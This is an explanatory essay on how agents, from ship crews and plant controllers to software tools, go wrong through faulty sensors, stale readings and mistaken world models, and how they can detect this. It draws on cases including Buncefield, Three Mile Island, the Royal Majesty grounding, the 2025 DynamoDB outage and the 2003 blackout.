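# Sensor failure, stale data and wrong world models: how agents can detect them and respond

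## How an agent's picture of the world becomes wrong

An agent is a system, run by people or automatic, that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal. A ship's bridge crew, an autopilot and a language model that calls software tools are all agents. They depend on measurements, messages and memories, any of which can be wrong without anyone intending it. A sensor sticks, a reading arrives late, a tool returns the wrong number, or conditions change after the agent last looked. Control engineers and accident investigators have dealt with such faults for decades in aircraft, ships and chemical plants, and machine learning researchers now encounter them in driverless cars, forecasting systems and software agents.

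### Observe, estimate, predict, act

The agent works in a loop. It receives telemetry, which is measurements sent to it from instruments, and combines them with what it had before into a state estimate, its best current account of the world. It uses this estimate to predict what will happen next, and then it acts. The action changes the world, and the loop starts again. The agent's world model is whatever it uses to make predictions. This could be equations in an autopilot, a trained network in some robots, or just the text in a language model's context.

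An agent has to estimate the state of the world because its sensors rarely show everything that matters. *World Models*, a survey of learned models by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), explains that the agent must infer the state from the history of its observations and actions. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, the manual for a safety engineering method of finding hazards in a design, uses "process model" for the internal beliefs on which a controller bases its decisions. A process model can be badly wrong even when every part of the machine works. One of the handbook's examples is a controller whose process model has the car in Park when it is in Reverse.

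Why doesn't the agent notice? The Kalman filter, a standard estimation method in navigation, makes the reason fairly easy to see. Cantone and Chirkis (2019), in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, a US Navy report, describe two processes. The filter carries its old estimate forward with a model, and it corrects the result with a measurement. For a single quantity the correction is:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

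The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction K of the residual, which is the difference between the sensor's reading and the prediction. K is P/(P + R), where P is the variance the filter assigns to its own prediction error and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. If P is 4 mm² and R is 12 mm², K is 0.25, and a reading 40 mm below the prediction lowers the estimate by 10 mm.

A linear filter calculates P, the variance of its estimate, from the model, the noise figures the designer chose and the timing of the measurements, but not from the readings themselves. So P is the same whether a gauge is working or stuck at exactly the predicted value. Cantone and Chirkis describe the matrix that holds these variances as reflecting "the opinion of the filter" about its accuracy; it doesn't measure the actual accuracy. Filters often also discard readings that are too far from the prediction.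 But the estimate behind that prediction may itself be wrong, and Cantone and Chirkis warn that this test can throw out good readings during violent manoeuvres.

An agent cannot measure how far its estimate is from the truth. It can only compare pieces of its information with each other, and it can detect an error when two of them disagree.

### A tank with a frozen gauge

A controller keeps the water level in a tank at 1.50 m. The tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres, and its only gauge sends one reading a second. Inflow and outflow balance, so the controller's world model predicts that the next level will equal the present one. The level changes at a rate of (inflow − outflow) / area. If outflow exceeds inflow by 0.002 cubic metres a second, the level falls by 0.002 / 2 = 0.001 m, or 1 mm, every second. With a working gauge, the controller would detect the fall within seconds and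 open the inlet.

If the gauge freezes at 1.50 m just as the imbalance begins, all 600 readings over the next ten minutes match the prediction and every residual is zero. Meanwhile the tank loses 1,200 litres and its level drops by 0.6 m to 0.90 m, even though the controller has followed its rules perfectly. If the gauge freezes at 1.49 m instead, the tank could overflow, because the controller keeps adding water to correct a one-centimetre shortfall that the gauge will show however much water is added.

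*Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator for major accident hazards, describes a similar case at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005. At 03:05 the level display for a petrol tank "flatlined" while a pipeline kept filling the tank, so the information in the control room was consistent with a tank that had stopped filling. Control room staff relied on alarms, but the gauge's three alarms all used the same frozen reading, which was below every alarm level. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring over 40 people.

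### Three causes that can look alike

Suppose that the controller's model predicts 1.50 m and the display shows 1.20 m. There are at least three ways to get there:

- The instrument is wrong. The gauge has drifted, and the tank still stands at 1.50 m.
- The information is old. The tank stood at 1.20 m five minutes ago, the controller has since refilled it, and the display has not caught up.
- The world no longer behaves as the model says. A pipe has cracked, the flows do not balance, and the tank really does stand at 1.20 m.

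Adding 0.30 m of water is sensible if the pipe has cracked, but if the gauge has drifted or the reading is old, it raises the level to 1.80 m. A drifted gauge needs to be replaced, an old reading needs to be updated, and a cracked pipe means the agent needs a new model. A single reading is not enough to tell these cases apart. A time stamp would show that the reading is old, and a second gauge would help to distinguish drift from a leak.

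The *STPA Handbook* classifies the causes slightly differently, by what happens to the feedback. The feedback may be wrong, the controller may misread or ignore correct feedback, the feedback may arrive late or never, or the designers may not have provided any. This list is useful because it includes cases in which no component has failed, which a search for broken parts would miss.

Errors in the world model tend to grow as it predicts further ahead. Zidan and colleagues note that when learned dynamics are inaccurate, long imagined sequences can drift away from the real environment. In the tank, if a model misses the imbalance of 0.002 cubic metres a second, its predicted level is wrong by 1 mm after one second, 60 mm after a minute and 600 mm after ten minutes. Frequent good readings keep this error small, so a poor model may go unnoticed until the readings stop.

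The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket in June 1995, with 1,509 people on board, after a failed sensor, an ageing position fix and an incomplete model left its officers with the wrong position. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading since the last known point, and the autopilot stopped correcting for the wind, current and sea that were pushing the ship west. The ship ended up about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Before the grounding, the officer on watch failed to act on several signs that the position was wrong, including a missing buoy, unexpected lights and discoloured water.

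### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that cannot detect its own errors can still track how uncertain it should be. Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Water pouring into the tank creates aleatoric uncertainty because it ripples the surface. Readings a second apart differ by a few millimetres, and a thousand more readings would not make the next ripple predictable. If nobody has measured the flow through the half-open outlet, the agent also has epistemic uncertainty about how fast the level will fall, which a short trial with a stopwatch would resolve.

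The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than these examples suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, points out that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although more data of the same kind cannot. Uncertainty about a coin toss is normally considered aleatoric, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a particular model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds contradictions in the distinction itself.

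The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is still useful to an agent with doubtful sensors, because the agent can reduce the first by gathering information but has to leave a margin for the second. However, if its model doesn't include the possibility that gauges freeze, the agent won't detect the frozen gauge from either estimate. More readings from that gauge won't help, so the agent needs data from another source.

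### The forms of sensor failure

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its terms from the car industry's safety standard, which separates a fault from its effects. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. It may produce an error, a gap between a measured value and the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, where the component stops doing its job. The paper groups faults in cameras, radar and laser scanners by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these.

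The agent usually sees only the effect on the data, and different causes can have the same effect. The table therefore classifies errors by the form they take in the data. It assumes that the tank's level has been falling by 1 mm a second for ten minutes and that the true level is now 0.90 m.

| Form | What the agent receives | What the display might show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No value | A blank |
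| Frozen | One value, repeated | 1.50 m |
| Biased | The true value plus a constant offset | 1.00 m, with an offset of 0.10 m |
| Drifting | The true value plus an offset that grows | 1.50 m, if the offset grows by 1 mm a second |
| Noisy | The true value with unusually wide scatter | Anything from 0.70 to 1.10 m |
| Delayed | The true value at an earlier time | 1.20 m, with a delay of five minutes |
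| Measuring a proxy | A correct value of something else | 0.81 m, from a pressure gauge scaled for water in a liquid 10% lighter |

The frozen gauge and the drifting one show the same number here for unrelated reasons. One form of fault can also turn into another. According to *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), a constant bias may be left over from an earlier drift. The table omits some faults, including spikes and attenuation (in which a sensor understates every swing), which Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. They class a stuck sensor with missing data because both remove information. Unlike missing data, though, a stuck sensor's readings can still look plausible.

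The table includes proxies because an instrument in perfect order can still mislead an agent if it measures something other than what the agent needs to know. The *STPA Handbook* describes sensors that report "correct but misleading information" and gives the example of an aircraft skidding along a runway with locked wheels. The wheel-speed sensor correctly shows zero, but a brake controller that uses wheel speed as aircraft speed will register the aircraft as stopped. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant similarly mistook an indicator of the command sent to a valve for an indicator of the valve's position.

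### Explicit and silent faults

An explicit fault produces an error message or a missing value, while a silent fault returns a value that is well formed and plausible but wrong. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart homes, makes much the same distinction for sensors, separating "fail-stop" faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults that leave it sending incorrect data. For software tools, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) contrasts signalled failures, such as a timeout, with unsignalled ones, where the status looks like success but the content is unusable. The unsignalled failures include empty and truncated results. A simple format check could often catch these, but it would miss a plausible wrong number.

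Silent faults are harder for agents to notice than explicit ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), language-model agents treated 91.3% of explicit tool faults as a problem, compared with 58.8% of silent ones.

A fault can be silent to an agent even when another part of the system reports it. When the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver lost its signal, it gave a one-second beep and showed some very small letters on its own screen. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm. When the main console switched to dead-reckoned positions, its display did not perceptibly change, so the officers there could not see that the signal was lost. The NTSB called this a "silent" failure mode.

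### Accident and deception

A false reading planted by an attacker can look identical to one from a faulty sensor, so the *STPA Handbook* treats an adversary as another possible cause in a scenario. In its aircraft example, the wheel-speed signal may arrive late because of filtering or because someone has attacked the network.

The defences differ, though, because an accidental fault does not adapt to the checks. Suppose the tank's controller raises an alarm whenever 60 consecutive readings agree to the millimetre, because a rippling surface should never produce that. A stuck gauge will still trigger the alarm in five years' time, but a saboteur who knew the rule would add a fake ripple. A fixed check can therefore keep working against accidents, even if it is publicly known, provided its designers thought of the right fault.

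Several checks can fail at once when their failures share a cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. At Buncefield, the tank's three level alarms all took their input from the same gauge, so they offered no protection when it stuck. A separate high-level switch, with its own sensor, should have closed the pipeline valves, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The COMAH Competent Authority found weak management of safety equipment behind both faults. The gauge had been sticking on and off since August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors had dealt with it effectively.

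## Establishing what each signal measures: Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the two instruments that did most to mislead the crew were working, unlike the gauge that misled operators at Buncefield, which had stuck. A panel light correctly showed that the power used to open a valve was off, and the crew wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. A gauge correctly showed a high water level in a tank, which they wrongly took to mean that the reactor had plenty of water.

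The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which the White House set up two weeks after the accident, estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90% of the reactor's fuel rods. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant, and the Commission expected a negligible effect on people's physical health. It put the direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

### The plant and its relief valve

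The reactor heated water that pumps circulated in a closed loop. A pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi) kept this water liquid far above its normal boiling point. In the steam generators, it heated a separate supply, the feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine.

In normal operation, the pressurizer was the only part of the circuit that contained steam. It was a tank of water with a cushion of steam on top that absorbed the water's expansion and contraction. A relief valve on the tank opened if the pressure rose too high. If the relief valve stuck open, the operators could close a block valve between it and the tank.

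Just after 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor's water warmed and expanded, and at 2,255 psi the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, although radioactive decay kept producing heat. The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, when the pressure fell to 2,205 psi, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, over 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line the operators were using.

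### A light that showed the command

The control panel's light for the relief valve was wired to the valve's power supply, so it showed only that the plant had commanded the valve to close. The light would look the same whether the valve then closed or stuck open, so it gave the crew no evidence that the valve had closed. Their confidence should have depended on how often such valves stick. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants built by the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers.

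One of the earlier failures happened at Three Mile Island, where the same valve stuck open about a year before the accident. The plant's owners responded by installing the indicator light, but it could not detect a stuck-open valve.

The crew made a similar mistake with the emergency feedwater. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps had started. But a valve on each of the two supply lines was closed, so no water reached the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted people who were trying to work out why the pressure was falling.

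### Why a full pressurizer looked like a full reactor

The crew had no gauge for the amount of water around the core. They inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, which is a sensible proxy in normal running. Leaving aside expansion with heat, the reasoning is:

water in the circuit = capacity outside the pressurizer − steam outside the pressurizer + water in the pressurizer

Normally, the reactor's cooling circuit contains steam only in the pressurizer. The rest of the circuit is full of water and has a fixed capacity, so a higher pressurizer level means more water in the circuit. Suppose (with invented figures) that 10 cubic metres of steam form in the reactor, pushing 6 cubic metres of water into the pressurizer and 4 out through an open valve. The pressurizer has gained 6 cubic metres of water, but the circuit as a whole has lost 4. The gauge accurately shows the pressurizer level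 rising while the total amount of water, which the operators care about, is falling.

At Three Mile Island, the level began to mislead the crew even before the water boiled. It started rising 48 seconds into the accident, first because a pump was adding water faster than the valve was losing it, and then because the water expanded once the steam generators had boiled dry. At two minutes the pressure dropped sharply, two emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute, and the level kept rising.

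The operators had learned in training to avoid "going solid", which means filling the pressurizer completely. A full pressurizer has no cushion of steam, so the pressure is harder to control and the system may suffer damage. So about two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later, the reactor's water reached its boiling point. Steam then pushed more water into the pressurizer. When the operators saw the level climb further, they began draining water from the circuit.

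The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the crew had not throttled the injection. This is plausible because the reactor lost 32,000 gallons of coolant in 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute, which is under a third of what the two pumps had been supplying.

The panel showed the reactor's pressure and temperature, which together were enough to reveal that the coolant was boiling. Water boils at about 650°F at 2,155 psi but at about 545°F at 1,000 psi, so a drop in pressure can make it boil without any rise in temperature. The Commission noted that no display combined the two readings to show that the coolant was turning to steam. The operators had to work this out themselves, and they had never had specific training in the dangers of boiling in the core.

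### The contrary evidence

Over the next two hours the plant's other instruments gave the crew a good deal of evidence that water was escaping.

| Time | What the instruments showed | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| From 4:02 | Pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose | They trusted the level and cut the injection |
| During the first two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | They blamed an old leak and leftover heat |
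| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor | They did not connect the water with the relief valve |
| About 4:20 | Neutron counts were above normal, a sign that steam was displacing water in the core | They did not recognise its meaning |
| About 4:20 | Temperature and pressure were rising in the containment building | They turned on its cooling equipment and fans |
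| Soon after 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water | They feared for the pumps and had stopped all four by 5:41 |
| About 6:00 | Radiation alarms sounded in the containment building | They had still not closed the block valve |

The drain pipe's temperature should have shown operators that the light was misleading, because the pipe heated up when steam passed through the valve. One of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks without anyone closing the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, testified that he had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. He recalled about 230°F on the morning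 of the accident and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. This was a reasonable first guess, and he could have tested it by checking the pipe again half an hour later, since leftover heat would have faded by then unless something was still heating the pipe.

The crew checked some of the surprising readings. When Frederick heard by telephone that there were more than six feet of water in the containment sump, he queried the control room computer and got the same answer. He then recommended stopping the sump pumps because he didn't know where the water came from and it might be radioactive. This was a careful response, but it didn't change the crew's belief about the relief valve.

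An open relief valve would have explained nearly everything in the table. To keep believing that it was closed, the crew had to explain away each item separately, a habit that researchers have also found in language models. If there were five such explanations, each independent and with a one-in-four chance of being right, all five would be right about once in a thousand times. The explanations at Three Mile Island were probably not fully independent, so the true odds were better than that, but five explanations that are each fairly plausible can still be very unlikely to all be right.

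The crew's use of fans and cooling equipment also hid some of the evidence by keeping the pressure in the containment building low. In this plant, only a rise in pressure to about 4 psi would automatically seal the building's pipes, and the pressure took nearly four hours to reach that level. An agent that corrects a symptom in this way has to remember that it did so, or it will mistake the improvement for a sign that the underlying problem is easing.

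George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and saw that the readings conflicted. He later testified that he had never seen the pressurizer level go off the top of its range while the pressure was low. But he could not tell from the conflict alone which conclusion to give up. Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, and the pressure began to rise. The crew did not restart the high-pressure injection for nearly another hour, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. They restored a steady flow at 8:26, and it probably took until about 10:30 to cover the core again.

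### Readings that nobody believed

The most direct evidence of damage came from thermocouples, temperature sensors at the top of the core. The plant computer printed question marks for anything above 700°F. Technicians then measured some of the thermocouples by hand and got several readings above 2,000°F and some that were implausibly low. Their superiors distrusted the whole set and did not act on it. Later calculations put parts of the core at 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The computer would have been more helpful if it had printed "above 700°F", because an off-scale reading still indicates a high temperature. The President's Commission found that several of the plant's instruments went off scale during the accident because they were not designed to track accident conditions.

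At 1:50 in the afternoon the people in the control room heard a thud, and a chart recorded a pressure spike of 28 psi in the containment building. Michael Ross, a supervisor, looked at the chart within a minute or two. He and his colleagues dismissed the spike as a possible instrument malfunction and took the noise for a slamming ventilation damper. In fact, hydrogen from the damaged core had exploded, but they did not realise this until late the next day. Each of their explanations was believable, but a faulty pressure sensor could not have made the noise, so they had to assume that the instrument had malfunctioned just as a damper slammed.

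The alarms were not much help. More than 100 went off in the early stages of the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Another operator, Craig Faust, later said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". One shift supervisor said that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even in normal operation. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind events and at one point jammed, losing information. With that delay, someone reading the printout at 5:45 would have seen alarms from the first 15 minutes of the accident.

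Investigators had much of the data they needed because Babcock & Wilcox had installed a temporary data recorder when the plant started up and never removed it. Their account of the pressures and temperatures therefore rests on recordings, but their account of what the crew thought about them rests on later testimony, which is less reliable. The drain pipe temperature Zewe remembered was about 55°F below the recorded maximum, and witnesses disagree about who suggested closing the block valve.

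### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced much the same situation with a reactor from the same supplier. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they relied on the level. But they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

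Several people understood what had nearly happened, but none of their warnings reached the utilities that ran the plants. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The engineer urged the company to give operators clear instructions. In January 1978, an official at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that operators might make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure and sent the work to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to respond.

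Davis-Besse shows that the mistake was repeatable. Two crews at different plants trusted the same proxy in the same circumstances because they shared a faulty world model, in which the pressurizer level always tracked the amount of coolant.

### A signal inventory

The accident suggests a procedure that designers can follow before anything goes wrong. For each signal, they write down what the instrument physically senses, what the agent infers from it, when that inference holds, and an independent signal that would show if the inference had failed. Here is the result for three of the plant's signals.

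| Signal | Physically sensed | Inferred | Holds when | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve light | Whether the power that opens the valve is on | The valve is closed | The valve obeys its command | Temperature of the drain pipe |
| Pressurizer level | Height of the water in one tank | The reactor has enough water | There is no steam elsewhere in the circuit, and the temperature is steady | Pressure and temperature, compared with the boiling point |
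| Emergency feedwater pumps running | Whether the pumps are turning | Water is reaching the steam generators | The valves on the supply lines are open | Water level in the steam generators |

The "holds when" column is the most useful. In the first and third rows, it contains a fact that the instrument does not measure and the agent assumes without evidence. In the second row, the condition fails during a loss of coolant, when operators most need to know how much water they have. Designers who filled in that row would see that they should not train people to control the plant by the level in an emergency.

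The independent check has to sense something different from the signal it checks. Three lights wired to the same power supply would all have agreed, so voting among them would not have helped. The check also needs maintenance. The drain pipe's temperature was in principle a good check on the light, but after weeks of tolerated leakage, a high reading looked normal.

Sometimes the inventory just shows how to convert a reading. At 7:20 that morning, a radiation monitor in the dome of the containment building showed 8 rems an hour. People in the control room knew that the monitor's lead shield cut the radiation by a factor of 100, so they interpreted the reading as about 800 rems an hour. Four minutes later, the station manager, Gary Miller, declared a general emergency.

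Software has commanded states too. When an agent calls a tool to send a message, a "success" response may mean only that a server has accepted the request. If the agent infers that the message arrived, it is assuming that every later step worked. It could check by asking for the recipient's copy.

After the accident, the NRC required instruments that fill the gaps in the first two rows. Control rooms had to have a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves were open or closed, and an unambiguous indication when the core was not getting enough cooling. For reactors like this one, the NRC's examples were meters that show how close the coolant is to boiling, used with measurements of the reactor vessel's water level and the core's temperature. The President's Commission had agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to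 manage.

An inventory covers only the situations its writers consider. Before 1979 the NRC and the industry concentrated on the sudden rupture of a huge pipe, which automatic equipment would have to handle because people could not react in time. They paid much less attention to small leaks, where operators have time to act and may misunderstand what is happening. Yet a 1974 government study of reactor safety had found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could lead to the same consequences. The Commission calculated from the study's figures that the country's reactors had already run long enough for an accident like Three Mile Island to be expected.

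### Were the operators to blame?

Other investigations named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. There is a good case for this, because the crew turned down a working safety system and left the block valve open although the drain pipe was far above the temperature at which their procedures required them to close it. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on, but argued that operator error did not explain the fundamental causes. The operators' training had not prepared them for a serious accident, and the procedures were confusing. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not even state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

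Davis-Besse is the best evidence for the Commission's view. A different crew made the same mistake there, which suggests that replacing the individuals is unlikely to help. The managers and engineers who arrived during the morning also struggled. At about 8 a.m. Miller knew from the radiation that some fuel was damaged, but he later testified that he had not really believed the core had been uncovered to any great extent.

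Yet the Davis-Besse crew closed their block valve after 20 minutes, which suggests that training does not explain all of the delay at Three Mile Island. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Davis-Besse reactor was at 9% power and its operators faced a much milder event. Training and design seem to explain most of the decision to cut the injection. The operators bear more responsibility for the delay in closing the block valve, though they share it with managers who had let the drain pipe run hot for weeks.

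The crew could close the block valve without a correct diagnosis, and doing so would also test whether the relief valve was leaking. If the relief valve had closed, shutting a second valve behind it would have changed very little. If the pressure recovered, the crew would have found their leak. Frederick testified at one point that they eventually closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

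## Checking how old the information is

The late alarm printouts at Three Mile Island were stale, meaning they were correct when recorded but too old to describe the plant's current state. An agent can't recognise a stale reading from its value alone, so it needs either a record of the reading's age or a way to find out whether anything has changed since.

### Five ways to track age

| Mechanism | How it works | What it misses |
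|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Each reading carries the time of measurement | A wrong clock, or a frozen gauge that keeps sending new timestamps |
| Sequence number | The sender numbers its messages in order | How much time has passed, and whether the messages have stopped |
| Heartbeat | The sender transmits at fixed intervals, even with nothing to report | A fault in any part of the sender that the heartbeat does not pass through |
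| Lease | A permission lapses after a fixed period unless the holder renews it | A holder that pauses, then acts after its lease has run out |
| Expiry time | The agent stops using a value at a set age | A change that happens sooner than the designer expected |

A timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that produces it. If the tank gauge's clock is a minute fast, a reading that is 50 seconds old seems to come from 10 seconds in the future. The controller should treat this as a clock fault, not as a very fresh reading. Where the stamp is added also matters. If the control room stamps readings on arrival, a reading that spent five minutes in transit looks new.

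Sequence numbers let a controller put readings in order without a clock. If reading 41 arrives after reading 42, the controller can discard it as the older of the two. But if the gauge stops after reading 600, that reading still has the highest number, so the controller can't tell from the sequence numbers that it is out of date. A heartbeat, which is a message the gauge sends at regular intervals, solves this problem because a missing message indicates that the gauge may have stopped.

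### How long a reading stays usable

Suppose that the tank's controller can tolerate an error of 5 cm in the level, and that the level changes by at most 1 mm a second. A reading is then usable for 50 / 1 = 50 seconds. More generally:

usable age = (tolerance − measurement error) / fastest rate of change

If ripples add an error of up to 5 mm, the usable age falls to 45 seconds. These 45 seconds run from the gauge's measurement until the controller's action takes effect. If the reading takes 10 seconds to arrive and the inlet valve takes 15 seconds to open, the controller has 20 seconds left to decide.

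The rate of change is the weakest part of the calculation. If the outlet jams fully open and the imbalance between outflow and inflow grows tenfold, the level falls by 10 mm a second and uses up the tolerance in 5 seconds. So designers should use the fastest plausible rate, even though this means taking more readings than the tank normally needs.

A good model can keep an old reading usable for longer. If the controller knows that the level is falling by between 0.8 and 1.2 mm a second, it can subtract 1 mm for each second since the reading. The error in its estimate then grows by at most 0.2 mm a second, and the reading is usable for 250 seconds instead of 50. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver carried its last position forward in much the same way, but its model left out the wind and current.

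Many facts, such as a price, an approval or the contents of a file, stay the same until someone changes them, rather than drifting like a water level. If changes come at random at an average rate λ, the chance that a value has changed after time t is 1 − e^(−λt). For a file that people change once an hour on average, the chance is about 10% after six minutes and 39% after half an hour. To keep it below 1%, an agent would have to reread the file every 36 seconds. No expiry time brings the risk to zero, so it is better to check such facts at the moment of use.

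### A check that came too early

On the night of 19 October 2025, a freshness check that ran too early caused an outage in Northern Virginia of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the addresses of servers. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how DynamoDB's address record became empty.

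A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan of which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. It then works through a list of DNS names, retrying whenever another Enactor is in the way. With invented plan numbers, this is what happened:

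1. Enactor A confirmed that plan 100 was newer than plan 99 and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. Enactor B took plan 150 and quickly applied it to every name.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main name and overwrote plan 150 with plan 100.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deleted plans much older than plan 150. This included plan 100, which was now in use, so all the addresses disappeared.

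The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their cached copies of the record expired.

Enactor A's check was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by the time A used it. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. The usual fix is to combine the comparison and the write into a single operation that nothing can interrupt, so that the record is replaced only if the current plan's number is below 100. The clean-up routine had a related flaw, because it used a plan's age to judge whether the plan was still needed. If it had checked the live record first, DynamoDB would have kept running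 on plan 100. An outdated list of servers might have caused some errors, but it would have been much better than an empty one.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

### Working servers taken out of use

The same outage shows how freshness checks can do harm when the checking system fails. Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, and a management program holds a lease on each physical machine that runs them. To keep a lease, the program must complete a check with the machine every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they began to fail, and the leases ran out over two and a half hours. Virtual servers already running were unaffected. But EC2 does not start new ones on a machine without a lease, so customers got "insufficient capacity" errors although the machines were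 working.

When DynamoDB came back, the management program had so many leases to restore that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the program. The program had restored every lease by 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered. One lapsed lease is good evidence that a machine has died, but when thousands lapse together, the fault is probably in whatever renews them.

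The health checks went wrong next. Load balancers spread traffic across servers, and a separate system tests them and removes any that fail. A backlog had delayed the network settings for new servers, and the testing system brought these servers into service before their settings arrived. Tests on healthy equipment failed, then passed, then failed again. The alternating results overloaded the testing system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the failover off, and the connection errors stopped. AWS has said it will cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during such a failover.

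The system treated a server as unhealthy when it failed a test, but the failure showed only that the server was unreachable at that moment. For a server that had started a minute earlier, network settings that had not yet arrived would explain the failure equally well. The system could have given new servers a grace period before acting on failures.

Amazon's customer support site was designed to bypass the account system if that system's responses failed. During the outage, the account system returned invalid responses without signaling a fault, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate users until 2:40 a.m.

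### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio. Both the local utility, FirstEnergy, and the regional grid coordinator, MISO, were working with outdated information that afternoon.

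MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and power flows. It normally ran every five minutes, and MISO used its results to test whether the grid could survive another failure. At about 12:15 its results stopped matching the measurements. A power line was out of service, but the model still showed it in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for that line's status. An analyst corrected the status and had a good result by 13:00. But he had switched off the five-minute schedule while troubleshooting, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

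Someone noticed at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again, because a second line, which also had no automatic link, had gone out of service at 14:02. An engineer suspected this line, but at 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that basis, until the operator phoned a neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out. MISO's tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to spread uncontrollably.

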